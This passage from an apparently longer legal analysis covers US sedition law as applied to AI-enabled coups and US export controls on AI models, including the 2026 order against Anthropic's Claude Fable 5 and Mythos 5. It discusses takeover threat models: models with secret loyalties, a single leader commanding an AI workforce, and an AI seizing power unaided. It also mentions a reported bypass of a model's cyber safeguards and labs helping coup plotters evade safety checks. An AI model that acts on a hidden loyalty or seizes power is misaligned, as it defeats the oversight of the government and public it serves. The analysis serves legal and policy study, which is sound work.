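This argument works well against a charge under section 2385. A founder who publishes an essay welcoming the end of the nation state is safe from prosecution for the essay. The many AI executives who warn that their products could be used for a coup are even safer, since they aren't advocating one.

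A free speech defence is much weaker against a charge of seditious conspiracy, because the Constitution does not protect an agreement to commit a crime, even if the agreement is only spoken. Omar Abdel Rahman, a cleric convicted over a plot to bomb New York landmarks, raised this defence to section 2384. A federal appeals court rejected it in 1999 because the section applies to people who conspire to use force, not to people who only advocate it. The agreed attack also doesn't have to be imminent. Two executives who agree to overthrow the government by force as soon as their model is good enough have already committed the crime, even if the model won't be ready for five years.

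James Lee Bright, a lawyer for Rhodes, called seditious conspiracy a "thought crime", according to WXXI News' *Judge reluctantly dismisses case against Oath Keepers militia group* (2026). Bright was right that the crime begins early, but he exaggerated, since one person's private thoughts are never enough.

The other part of the argument concerns evidence. The Supreme Court wrote in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943) that prosecutors may not prove a conspiracy by "piling inference upon inference". To convict a lab from its research alone, a jury would have to infer that its leaders expected to build AGI, expected it to be able to defeat the government, wanted this to happen, and had agreed to make it happen by force. The jury might easily infer the first two, but it would have to guess at the others.

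In 2012, a judge acquitted members of the Hutaree, a Michigan militia, of seditious conspiracy. They had guns and had talked about killing police officers and fighting the government, but the judge found that the evidence didn't show a concrete agreement to fight the federal government. Prosecutors would find it even harder to convict a lab that had only computers and a business plan.

But *Direct Sales* is an awkward case for an AI company to rely on, because the company in it lost. It had sold huge quantities of morphine by mail to a doctor who was supplying the drug illegally, and the Court upheld its conviction for conspiracy. The Court used the line about inferences to explain why an earlier case, about sellers who supplied sugar and yeast to bootleggers, had come out differently. Anyone may buy sugar, but morphine is dangerous and the law restricts its sale, so a jury could more easily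 infer that a company selling so much of it meant to help with a crime. A company that rented a powerful hacking model to a group it knew was planning a coup might look more like the morphine seller, especially if it had helped the group evade its own safety checks.

With written plans, jurors also would not have to infer an agreement. If a lab's executives left messages about which bases to disable first, jurors could read the agreement in them, much as the jurors at Rhodes's trial heard him talk about rifles.

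### Knowing is not agreeing

The most detailed account of how someone might seize power with AI is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation. They point out that people who attempt coups have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that could do their work would remove that obstacle. They worry in particular about AI workforces that obey one leader, models with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most dangerous AI abilities. The law applies very differently to each, depending on who has agreed to what.

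In the simplest case, a lab knows that its system may become stronger than the state and keeps building it. This is not seditious conspiracy, even if the lab's leaders acknowledged the risk in a memo to investors, because knowing that the system could be used to overthrow the government is different from agreeing to use it that way. It isn't rebellion either, because nobody is rising against the government. The lab may be reckless, but recklessness is not enough for either crime. Today's leading developers are in roughly this position, as far as outsiders can tell.

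### Executives who agree to seize power

Suppose three executives keep the lab's best model for themselves, the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. They agree to use it to take over the army's drones and install a government of their choice. They have committed seditious conspiracy, and prosecutors could charge them before the model had done anything. An engineer who joined the plan would also be guilty, but not one who only kept the servers running without knowing about it.

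The executives might say they were saving the country from a dangerous president or from a foreign power with its own AGI. David Sklansky, a former federal prosecutor quoted by Stanford Law School at the time of the first Oath Keepers trial, said that people who believe they are helping protect the government arguably lack the guilty state of mind, but the jury still convicted Rhodes. Kelly also refused to treat motive as part of the crime, so people who intend to stop a law by force cannot defend themselves by showing they thought officials were misapplying it. The executives' defence would be stronger if they really believed they were acting on the government's behalf, for instance because an official had asked them to.

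If the same three people agreed to take power by winning elections with very persuasive AI advertising, section 2384 would not apply, because they would not have agreed to use force. They might still break election or fraud laws.

### A secretly loyal model

A model has a secret loyalty if somebody has trained it to serve one person's interests while it appears to serve its users. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are especially worried about this because governments may come to run their armies and offices with AI that they did not build. Years later, the systems could act against the government at that person's command.

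If two people build a hidden loyalty to themselves into a model as part of an agreed plan to use force against the government, they are guilty of seditious conspiracy from the moment they agree. But investigators might discover that the model favours its maker without learning why, since a hidden preference could also be a scheme to sell more software. They would need messages or a witness to connect it with a coup.

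A founder who plants the loyalty without help from anyone else probably commits neither crime until the attack begins. Section 2384 requires "two or more persons", and a model is not a person. Section 2383 has no such requirement, but there is no rebellion yet. This gap hardly mattered when the sections were new, because nobody could overthrow the United States without accomplices. AGI could make it matter by replacing the accomplices, who might have refused, left evidence or told the police. Even after the attack starts, the founder's lawyer could argue, as in a treason case, that one person and some software are not enough, though a court would have good reason to call it a "rebellion" if the army were under fire.

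### A president who refuses to leave

Like the treason statute, sections 2383 and 2384 contain no exception for people in office. Section 2384, as both judges read it in the Capitol cases, would cover a president who plotted with aides to use AI-controlled forces to stop Congress from counting electoral votes.

The obstacle is *Trump v. United States* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that former presidents have broad immunity from criminal prosecution. The immunity is absolute when a president uses powers the Constitution gives to the president alone. For other official acts, prosecutors must overcome a presumption of immunity. Unofficial acts have no immunity, but courts may not examine the president's motives when deciding which acts are official, and prosecutors generally may not use official acts as evidence. This makes intent very hard to prove. Commanding the armed forces is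 an official duty, so a president could argue that orders to military AI systems were official whatever their purpose. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that a president who ordered a military coup to stay in power would be immune. The majority called such warnings extreme but did not say the example was wrong.

The timing could make a large difference. Mehta noted that a president's term ends automatically at noon on 20 January. From then on, a former president who stayed in the White House behind a ring of armed drones would be a private citizen using force against the new government, and immunity for official acts would not cover this.

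The immunity also covers only the president. Aides, generals and company executives who joined the plot could be tried unless the president pardoned them. Before AI, that risk offered some protection, because a president needed many people willing to take it. With an AI workforce loyal to the president, fewer people would have to join, and a later government would have fewer people to prosecute. The president would not face federal prosecution while in power, because the Justice Department has a longstanding policy against prosecuting a sitting president.

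### An AI that acts on its own

If an AI seized power although nobody wanted it to, there would be no seditious conspiracy, because no two people would have agreed to it. Even if the attack were called a rebellion, a court could not convict the AI, because it is not a person. Its developers would not be guilty of starting a rebellion merely because they had ignored warnings.

Someone who helped the AI after the attack began could be in more trouble. An engineer who saw what was happening and gave the AI more computing power, hoping it would win, would arguably be giving "aid or comfort" to a rebellion under section 2383. The engineer could reply that a rebellion means an uprising by people who owe obedience to the government, and a court could reasonably agree, because Congress had only people in mind when it wrote the section.

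## Does export control law treat an AI model as a weapon or a dual-use item?

US export law normally treats an AI model as a dual-use item, not a weapon. At present this usually means little control, because neither of the government's two lists of controlled items has an entry for the weights of a general-purpose model. The Commerce Department created such an entry in January 2025, never enforced it and repealed it in November 2026. Export law applies only when somebody sends a model abroad or releases it to a foreigner in the United States, so training a model is not itself an export.

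An AI company is much more likely to break export law than the laws on treason or sedition, because it can break export law without helping an enemy or plotting against the government.

### Two lists and a residual class

An exporter first checks the US Munitions List, part of the ITAR, the rules the State Department issues under the Arms Export Control Act. The list covers weapons and other military equipment, along with the technical data needed to design, make or operate them. Exporting anything on it usually requires the department's approval. An exporter who is unsure whether an item is on the list can ask the department for a ruling.

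If the item is not on the Munitions List, the exporter checks the Commerce Control List in the EAR, which BIS runs under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its entry and on the destination. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classed as EAR99. This class includes most consumer goods, and companies can send them to most places without a licence.

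Both lists mostly describe items by their designed function or by technical measurements. A general-purpose model does not become a munition just because it could plan a military campaign better than a human commander. Under the ITAR, a buyer's intent to use an item for military purposes does not settle its classification either, so the Pentagon can use a commercial chatbot without legally turning it into a weapon. But if a contractor trained a model to guide a missile, the model would probably count as software for a weapon.

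The State Department could still decide that AGI is a weapon. It can place an item in the last category of the Munitions List, which is for articles that no other entry covers. The Arms Export Control Act also bars courts from reviewing the designation of an item as a defence article. A developer could probably still argue in court that the control was unconstitutional, but it could not argue that the model was too useful to civilians to be a munition.

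### Weights, code, methods and answers

A single AI model consists of several things that the export rules classify separately.

The weights of a general-purpose model are now normally EAR99, as is most of the source code, the human-readable program that defines the model's structure and runs the training. BIS has occasionally controlled AI software with a narrow purpose. In January 2020, for example, it began to require licences for certain software designed to train neural networks to analyse geospatial images.

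Under the EAR, knowledge of how to train a model, such as which data to use and in what order, is "technology", meaning information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. Technology is generally classified according to the item it helps to make. Know-how for making advanced chips, for example, is on the Commerce Control List because the chips are. General-purpose models have no entry on the list, so complete instructions for building AGI would probably be EAR99.

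Export control law classifies a model's answers by their content. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that the ITAR's definition of "technical data" does not distinguish between information from a human engineer and from an AI model. A model can therefore be EAR99 while one of its answers is on the Munitions List.

### Exports that never leave the country

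Sending an item out of the United States is an export, whether by ship or by email. Under the EAR, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons.

The ITAR version of this rule is stricter because it counts every country where the person has ever held citizenship. Suppose an engineer born in China gave up Chinese citizenship and became a Canadian. Showing this engineer a controlled document is an export to Canada under the EAR, but under the ITAR it is also an export to China, and the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for China.

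In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a brief glimpse of an item may not be enough to count as a "release" of technology, and that merely having the potential to access technology is not enough. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone a model's weights probably is a release. It is less clear whether letting someone send prompts to the model is a release, or an export at all. That question was central to the June 2026 order.

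BIS's 2025 rule suggests that handing over weights can be a deemed export even inside the United States. It put weights under "technology" and exempted releases to certain foreign employees, an exemption BIS would not have needed if handing over weights had never been a deemed export. A lab might argue otherwise because the deemed export rule covers source code but excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read, and weights are about as hard to read.

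Officials have been cautious about using deemed-export controls because AI labs employ many foreigners. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the administration generally exempted emerging technologies from these controls out of concern for American business.

### Publishing removes the control

Export law mostly does not cover publicly available information. Under the EAR, technology and software are "published" once they are available to the public without restrictions on passing them on, and posting them on a public website is enough. Published items are not subject to the EAR, so a company that releases a model's weights for free download does not need a licence from BIS.

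However, Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* points out that whether an open-weight model counts as published can depend on its licence. If the licence lets people download the weights but forbids them to share copies, BIS could argue that the weights are not published.

The EAR also exclude the results of fundamental research, which is research that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted restrictions on doing so. A university group studying how neural networks learn would normally qualify, but a frontier lab that keeps its best training methods secret would not, even if its scientists were doing very similar work.

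The equivalent exclusion in the ITAR is called "public domain" and is narrower. It covers fundamental research at universities and information available through particular channels, such as bookshops and public libraries. The State Department has also treated posting unpublished technical data online as an export, a position it took in 2013 against a company that had posted files for 3D-printed guns. If the department put frontier weights on the Munitions List, a lab could not safely assume that publishing them would free them from control.

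One practical reason to exclude published weights from export controls is that developers lose control of them after publication, as *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes. But the exclusion applies however dangerous the model is. A developer may therefore need a licence to send AGI weights to one foreign laboratory, but not to publish the same weights for the whole world.

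### The rule that named model weights

On 13 January 2025, BIS released the first control specifically for the weights of frontier models. Its code was 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why officials chose to control model weights. Other developers can often find a model's basic structure in public documents or work it out, which may be much easier than training new weights. A thief who gets the weights can also copy them and send them anywhere immediately. BIS worried that such models could help people with little expertise make chemical or biological weapons, or support powerful cyberattacks.

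The control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. BIS believed no existing model met the criteria but expected some to soon. A developer would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, with exceptions for companies from the United States and 18 close partners. Applications for most other recipients would have faced a presumption of denial. The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet.

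Open-weight models were exempt, as were two kinds of closed model (models whose weights their owners keep private). The first kind was a lightly modified open model. A developer could train published weights further and keep the result private without triggering the control, provided the extra training used no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. If the open model had used 5 × 10^26 operations, another 4 × 10^25 would have been within the limit, but another 7 × 10^25 would not.

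BIS also exempted any closed model that was less powerful than the most powerful open one, measuring power by the number of operations used in training. The exemption was sensible in principle, since requiring a licence for a weaker model achieves little when a rival can download a stronger one. But a model trained with more operations is not always more capable. If somebody had published a mediocre model trained inefficiently with 10^27 operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have been exempt, including much better ones.

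The threshold of 10^26 operations in 4E091 had the same weakness as the identical one in California's law. If BIS had kept and enforced 4E091, the rule would not have covered most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, however capable they were.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before then, Commerce said in a press release that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

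4E091 stayed legally in effect for another year and a half, although many people took the non-enforcement policy as its end and Harvard Law Review wrote that BIS had rescinded the rule that month. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, confirmed that the rule had remained in effect. It also decided that the non-enforcement policy was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. So when Commerce restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, the government's regulations still included a control on model weights, which it had promised not to enforce.

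Commerce formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026 in an interim rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The same rule restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese developers.

### What control on weights remains

EAR99 items still need a licence in some cases. A company needs one to send model weights to an embargoed country or to a party on the Entity List, such as the data centre firm Megaspeed. It also needs one if it knows that the recipient will use the weights for certain purposes, such as making chemical or biological weapons, or that they are going to the military intelligence service of China, Russia or another listed country. "Knowledge" here includes being aware of a high probability, so a company can't protect itself by ignoring obvious warnings.

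These controls depend on who receives the weights and why. In principle, an American developer could sell the weights of a frontier model to an ordinary software company in Shanghai without a licence, provided it had no reason to suspect a forbidden use. Under 4E091, BIS would almost certainly have refused a licence to export a model above the threshold.

BIS can close this gap for an individual company by sending it an is-informed letter, which requires a licence for specified transactions without public rulemaking. Commerce sent Anthropic one in June 2026, relying on its power over items that might reach foreign military intelligence and on a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source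 code, as the controlled item. Repealing 4E091 therefore removed a predictable rule but left the government able to control a particular model at short notice.

### When the answer is the controlled item

The Law Reform Institute, a group that studies how export law applies to AI, tested whether publicly available models could produce military technical data. It worked with an expert who had analysed for the State Department whether items belonged on the Munitions List. They asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of weapons and equipment. Every model produced information that was likely ITAR-controlled in at least one category.

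The testers asked straightforward questions and did not use "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, so a determined adversary would probably have obtained more. But the test was only a proof of concept and did not measure how often the models produced such information. The result is also hard for outsiders to check, because the institute kept the categories secret to avoid helping people evade the rules.

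Nobody built anything from the answers to check their accuracy, either. Accuracy affects the legal conclusion as well as the danger, because the ITAR cover information required to design or make a weapon, and a company could argue that a plausible but wrong design does not count as required information. The expert's view also wasn't an official ruling, which only the State Department can give.

The exclusions for public information cover a model's answer when it repeats a published textbook. But a model trained largely on public text can also combine scattered facts into a design that nobody has published. Just Security argues that such an answer is not in the public domain just because the facts behind it were, or because anyone can use the model. The model gives the answer to one person and does not publish it to everyone. This seems right for a new design, but it will often be hard to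 tell whether a model has combined public facts or added to them.

Just Security concludes that if a user in China obtains controlled data from an American model, the exporter is most likely the company that developed the model and gave the user access. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of the item. The Chinese user is the recipient, while the company decides who can use the model and which safeguards to install, even if it cannot predict what the model will write.

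That reasoning is harder to apply to other arrangements. If an American engineer obtains the data from the model and emails it to Shanghai, the engineer looks like the exporter, because the model's owner sent the data only to someone in the United States. If a user in Shanghai runs an open-weight model on a local computer, nothing leaves the United States when the model answers, so it is hard to identify an exporter.

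Treating the developer as the exporter creates a serious compliance problem. An expert may need hours to decide whether a document is controlled, while a model answers in seconds. Whether an answer is allowed also depends on the user's nationality and location. A company might be free to send an answer to a Canadian in Canada, need a licence to show it to a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to send it to a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about both their nationality and their location. If the developer blocked every topic that might be controlled, the model would be much less useful to ordinary engineers.

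Labs face the same problem internally. A foreign employee may have access to an unreleased model that is more capable than the public version and has fewer safeguards. If the model gives that employee controlled data, the lab may have made a deemed export. Defence contractors and universities handle similar risks with technology control plans, under which they screen staff, restrict access and keep records. A lab could similarly log what employees ask its internal models.

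Overly strict rules could also hinder safety work. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be making such weapons more likely. For example, a safety team has to elicit dangerous answers from a model to test for them, but may need a licence to show those answers to a foreign colleague.

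Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, agreed in Lawfare that the EAR's definition of "technology" arguably covers some of a model's outputs. But restricting dangerous answers does not automatically justify banning foreigners from using the whole model. If the developer's filters reliably block those answers, there is little reason to stop foreigners from using the model for everything else.

### Penalties and states of mind

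Civil liability is generally strict under both sets of rules, so a developer can be liable even if a user tricked its model into revealing controlled data. ECRA sets the maximum civil fine for each violation at the greater of $300,000, which BIS raises with inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. BIS can also ban an offender from exporting. The maximum civil fine for most ITAR violations is more than $1.2 million or twice the transaction's value.

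Criminal penalties apply only to people who act wilfully, which broadly means that they know their conduct is unlawful. Under either statute, the maximum is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation.

John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, went to prison partly for a deemed export. While developing plasma devices for Air Force drones, he gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data from the project. He also took project documents to China, although a university official had warned that the work was subject to export controls. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld his convictions. The court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew the exports were unlawful, but not that he knew the data were on the Munitions List.

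By that standard, a lab whose chatbot unexpectedly gives a foreigner a missile design risks a fine, but nobody there has committed a crime. An executive who learns from the lawyers that such disclosures are illegal and tells the staff to let them continue could be prosecuted.

### A model trained in Nevada

Suppose an American lab trains a frontier model in Nevada using 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the old threshold. One of its permanent employees is an engineer from India on a work visa. The lab copies the finished weights to its own data centre in Ireland and publishes them six months later.

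Training the model in Nevada is not an export, because the weights stay there and nobody abroad receives anything. This would also have been true under 4E091, which covered transferring weights but not creating them. It would still be true if the lab expected the model to become more powerful than the government.

But the lab makes its first export before the model exists. The Indian engineer needs unpublished source code and training methods to do the job, and sharing them is a deemed export to India. Both are normally EAR99, so the lab needs no licence. Giving the engineer the finished weights is another deemed export. Even 4E091 would have allowed this, because the rule exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or a partner country, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) explains. If the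 engineer became a US permanent resident, sharing the weights would no longer be a deemed export.

Copying the weights to Ireland is an ordinary export, even though the lab is sending them to itself. Today it would normally need no licence. Under 4E091, the lab would have needed either a licence or an exception, and Ireland was on the list of low-risk destinations. To use the exception, the lab would have had to meet security standards in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). These included keeping the weights on devices that no other organisation used and limiting how fast data could leave them, to make the model harder to steal.

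An encrypted backup might not count as an export, because the EAR exclude unclassified data that the sender protects with strong end-to-end encryption, unless the sender deliberately stores it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. But the lab has to decrypt the weights to run the model in Ireland, so it could not rely on this exclusion there.

The unpublished weights remain subject to the EAR after they reach Ireland. Sending them on to Singapore would be a "reexport", and giving them to a Chinese citizen who works at the Irish data centre would be a "deemed reexport" to China. Neither would normally need a licence while the weights are EAR99, but an is-informed letter could immediately impose a licence requirement.

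Once the lab publishes the weights without restrictions on sharing, neither the weights nor the copy in Ireland is subject to the EAR any longer. A Chinese military intelligence agency could then download them without anyone needing a licence, although the lab would have needed one to send the agency the same file the day before.

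## What happened when the United States put export controls on a frontier model?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two newest AI models. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut the models down for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it. Export law gave Commerce a reasonable basis for controlling who handled the models' weights, but a weak one for controlling who could prompt the models. Officials have since used the threat of another order to press AI companies to cooperate.

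### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding weaknesses in computer systems and defending them.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with the White House on Thursday. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which draws on reporting by Politico, describes about 24 hours of talks in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others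 tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told them that the problem was narrow. Officials reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down.

Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an "is-informed" letter, which needs no public rulemaking. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the letter covered sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person in the United States. The last restriction applied to Anthropic's engineers if they were in the country on work visas. Lutnick also threatened criminal penalties, as PYMNTS's *Commerce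 Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported.

Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but they lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access in the middle of an evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates the shutdown to 13 June, but Anthropic announced it on the evening of 12 June.

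The order did not stop Anthropic from keeping the weights, running the models for its American staff or training a stronger successor. Export controls can cut a lab off from foreign customers and employees, but they do not prohibit it from owning a powerful model.

On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the controls in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained under export controls, so the model with fewer safeguards became available again first, presumably because officials could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

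A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter to block the method Amazon had found. According to the letter, as reported in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had also committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to a hearing.

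### Was the danger real?

Officials said Anthropic would not listen. According to NDTV, one told reporters that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's complaint about how Anthropic had reacted to the warnings. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the bypass could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

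Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It tested weaker models already on the market, including a competitor's, and found that they could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. It also argued that nobody can yet build a model that no user can trick, so Commerce's standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic complained that Congress had never set up a fair procedure for blocking models, but it did not object to the government having that power. Amodei had written earlier that month that officials should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment.

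The public evidence favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order came from the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said such assessments are the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models. But Anthropic says the center's researchers have tested both the original and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and consider them extraordinarily strong. Without seeing the government's evaluation, outsiders can't tell what it found that Anthropic's tests did not.

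### The two legal grounds

The first lawyers to comment had to guess at the order's legal basis, because Bloomberg did not publish the letter until 16 June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) correctly identified ECRA as the likely statute, but discussed Commerce's power over exports that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction, whereas Lutnick had relied on other provisions. The article's main observation still holds. BIS had regularly sent is-informed letters to chip companies about particular customers, often as a first step towards a public rule, but it had never used one against every foreigner in the world.

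One of Lutnick's two grounds was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Frontier AI is a clear example of an emerging technology, and the section lists an is-informed notice as an example of an interim control.

Part of the problem is the word "technology". Under ECRA, technology is always information for some item, and the law firm Mayer Brown points out that the letter never identifies the item. Commerce could answer that a model's weights are the information needed to use the model, which is a fair reading and close to the one BIS adopted in its 2025 rule on weights. But that reading supports a control on the weights, which Anthropic's customers never receive.

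Commerce may also have skipped a required process. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that they believed section 4817 requires before it treats something as an emerging technology. They also asked whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Kessler answered part of this in testimony, saying that no interagency review took place and that is-informed letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do. That may be right for is-informed letters in general, but it doesn't explain why Commerce could use section 4817 without following the process attached to it.

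The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, or serve their purposes. BIS can therefore require a licence even for a model that would otherwise be EAR99.

Mythos 5's reported cyberattack capabilities make it reasonable to worry about Chinese or Russian military intelligence obtaining it, and Mayer Brown accepts that the worry has a factual basis. It is much harder to justify a ban that also covers, for example, a Canadian accountant. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve.

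Commerce's best reply is that people with access to the model could pass it on. A Chinese officer could use an account opened in Toronto, much as restricted chips have allegedly reached China through Singapore. Evidence that this had already happened would strengthen the reply. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos, but nobody has publicly explained the basis for that suspicion. Anthropic responded that officials had never raised it in their talks and that the company blocks access from inside China, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*. Even a well-founded fear of diversion would more easily justify identity checks, or a licence requirement for risky destinations, than a rule covering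 every foreign person.

The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic had another way to avoid the controls, because the EAR do not control published software and the public had wide access to Fable 5. This argument seems weak because the exclusion covers software that people can freely obtain and pass on. The public could use Fable 5, but Anthropic had never published its weights.

### Does a company export anything by answering a prompt?

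Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to fix a payroll program. The prompt goes to a data centre in the United States, where the model runs and its weights stay, and a few hundred lines of corrected code come back. Both of Lutnick's grounds require an export, a reexport or a transfer, so the order could cover this programmer only if Anthropic exports something in the exchange.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the order's legal framework "facially plausible" but thought the legal case depended on what Commerce was treating as the export. The weights fit export law best, but a control on them would affect only the foreign employees who work with them at Anthropic, who might include researchers the company needed to repair its safeguards. To cover the programmer in Toronto, Commerce has to treat either access to the model or the model's answer as the export.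 Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, before the letter was public. Its text later showed that Commerce had named the models themselves.

Treating access as an export conflicts with what BIS had told companies for years. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that a customer's remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied widely on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. The 2016 rule on potential access supports the same interpretation. An agency may change how it interprets its own rules, but a court would expect it to acknowledge the change and give reasons. Lutnick did not acknowledge a change or give reasons for one in his letter.

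Congress seems to have shared the old understanding. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. If BIS already had that power, the House would not have needed the bill. This is useful evidence but not proof, since legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt. One chamber's vote in 2026 also can't determine what Congress meant in 2018.

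Backlist's *Why Commerce's Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* summarises a similar critique, that access to a hosted model may not be an export of any item. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, wrote that what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Reddie also pointed out that if access counts as a release, as the government's theory holds, a company can make an export even when the model, the user and the data centre are all in California.

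One argument for the government relies on distillation, which is training one model on another's answers so that it gains some of the other's abilities. A foreign lab that sends Fable 5 enough questions can copy part of what makes it valuable without access to its weights. Anthropic could hardly dismiss this risk, because it has often accused Chinese labs such as DeepSeek of distilling its models.

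Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that computers run. The deemed export rule excludes object code, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of slow, costly reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a release of the source code, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat a release of the model. The comparison isn't perfect, because distillation can be cheap for a well-funded lab, and BIS didn't have such labs in mind when it wrote the object code rule. But distillation takes a huge number of questions, so it might justify a limit on bulk use, and it has little to do with one programmer working on payroll code.

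The government's other argument is that some of a model's answers are controlled technology, and that a company clearly releases that technology when it sends them to a foreign user. This avoids the problem of access. However, as Harvard Law Review points out, Lutnick's letter imposed the licence requirement on the models and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone make. Commerce would also have to defend a ban on all use as a precaution against unreliable filters, so the dispute over how serious Amazon's discovery was would also decide the legal question.

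Harvard Law Review concludes that if access is not a release, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreign users inside the United States. The same reasoning largely applies to users abroad, because Anthropic does not send them the model. The order's legal basis looks stronger for foreign engineers who can copy or inspect the weights, though Commerce would still have to explain why an engineer from Canada poses a risk of diversion to Chinese military intelligence.

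### Other powers Commerce might have used

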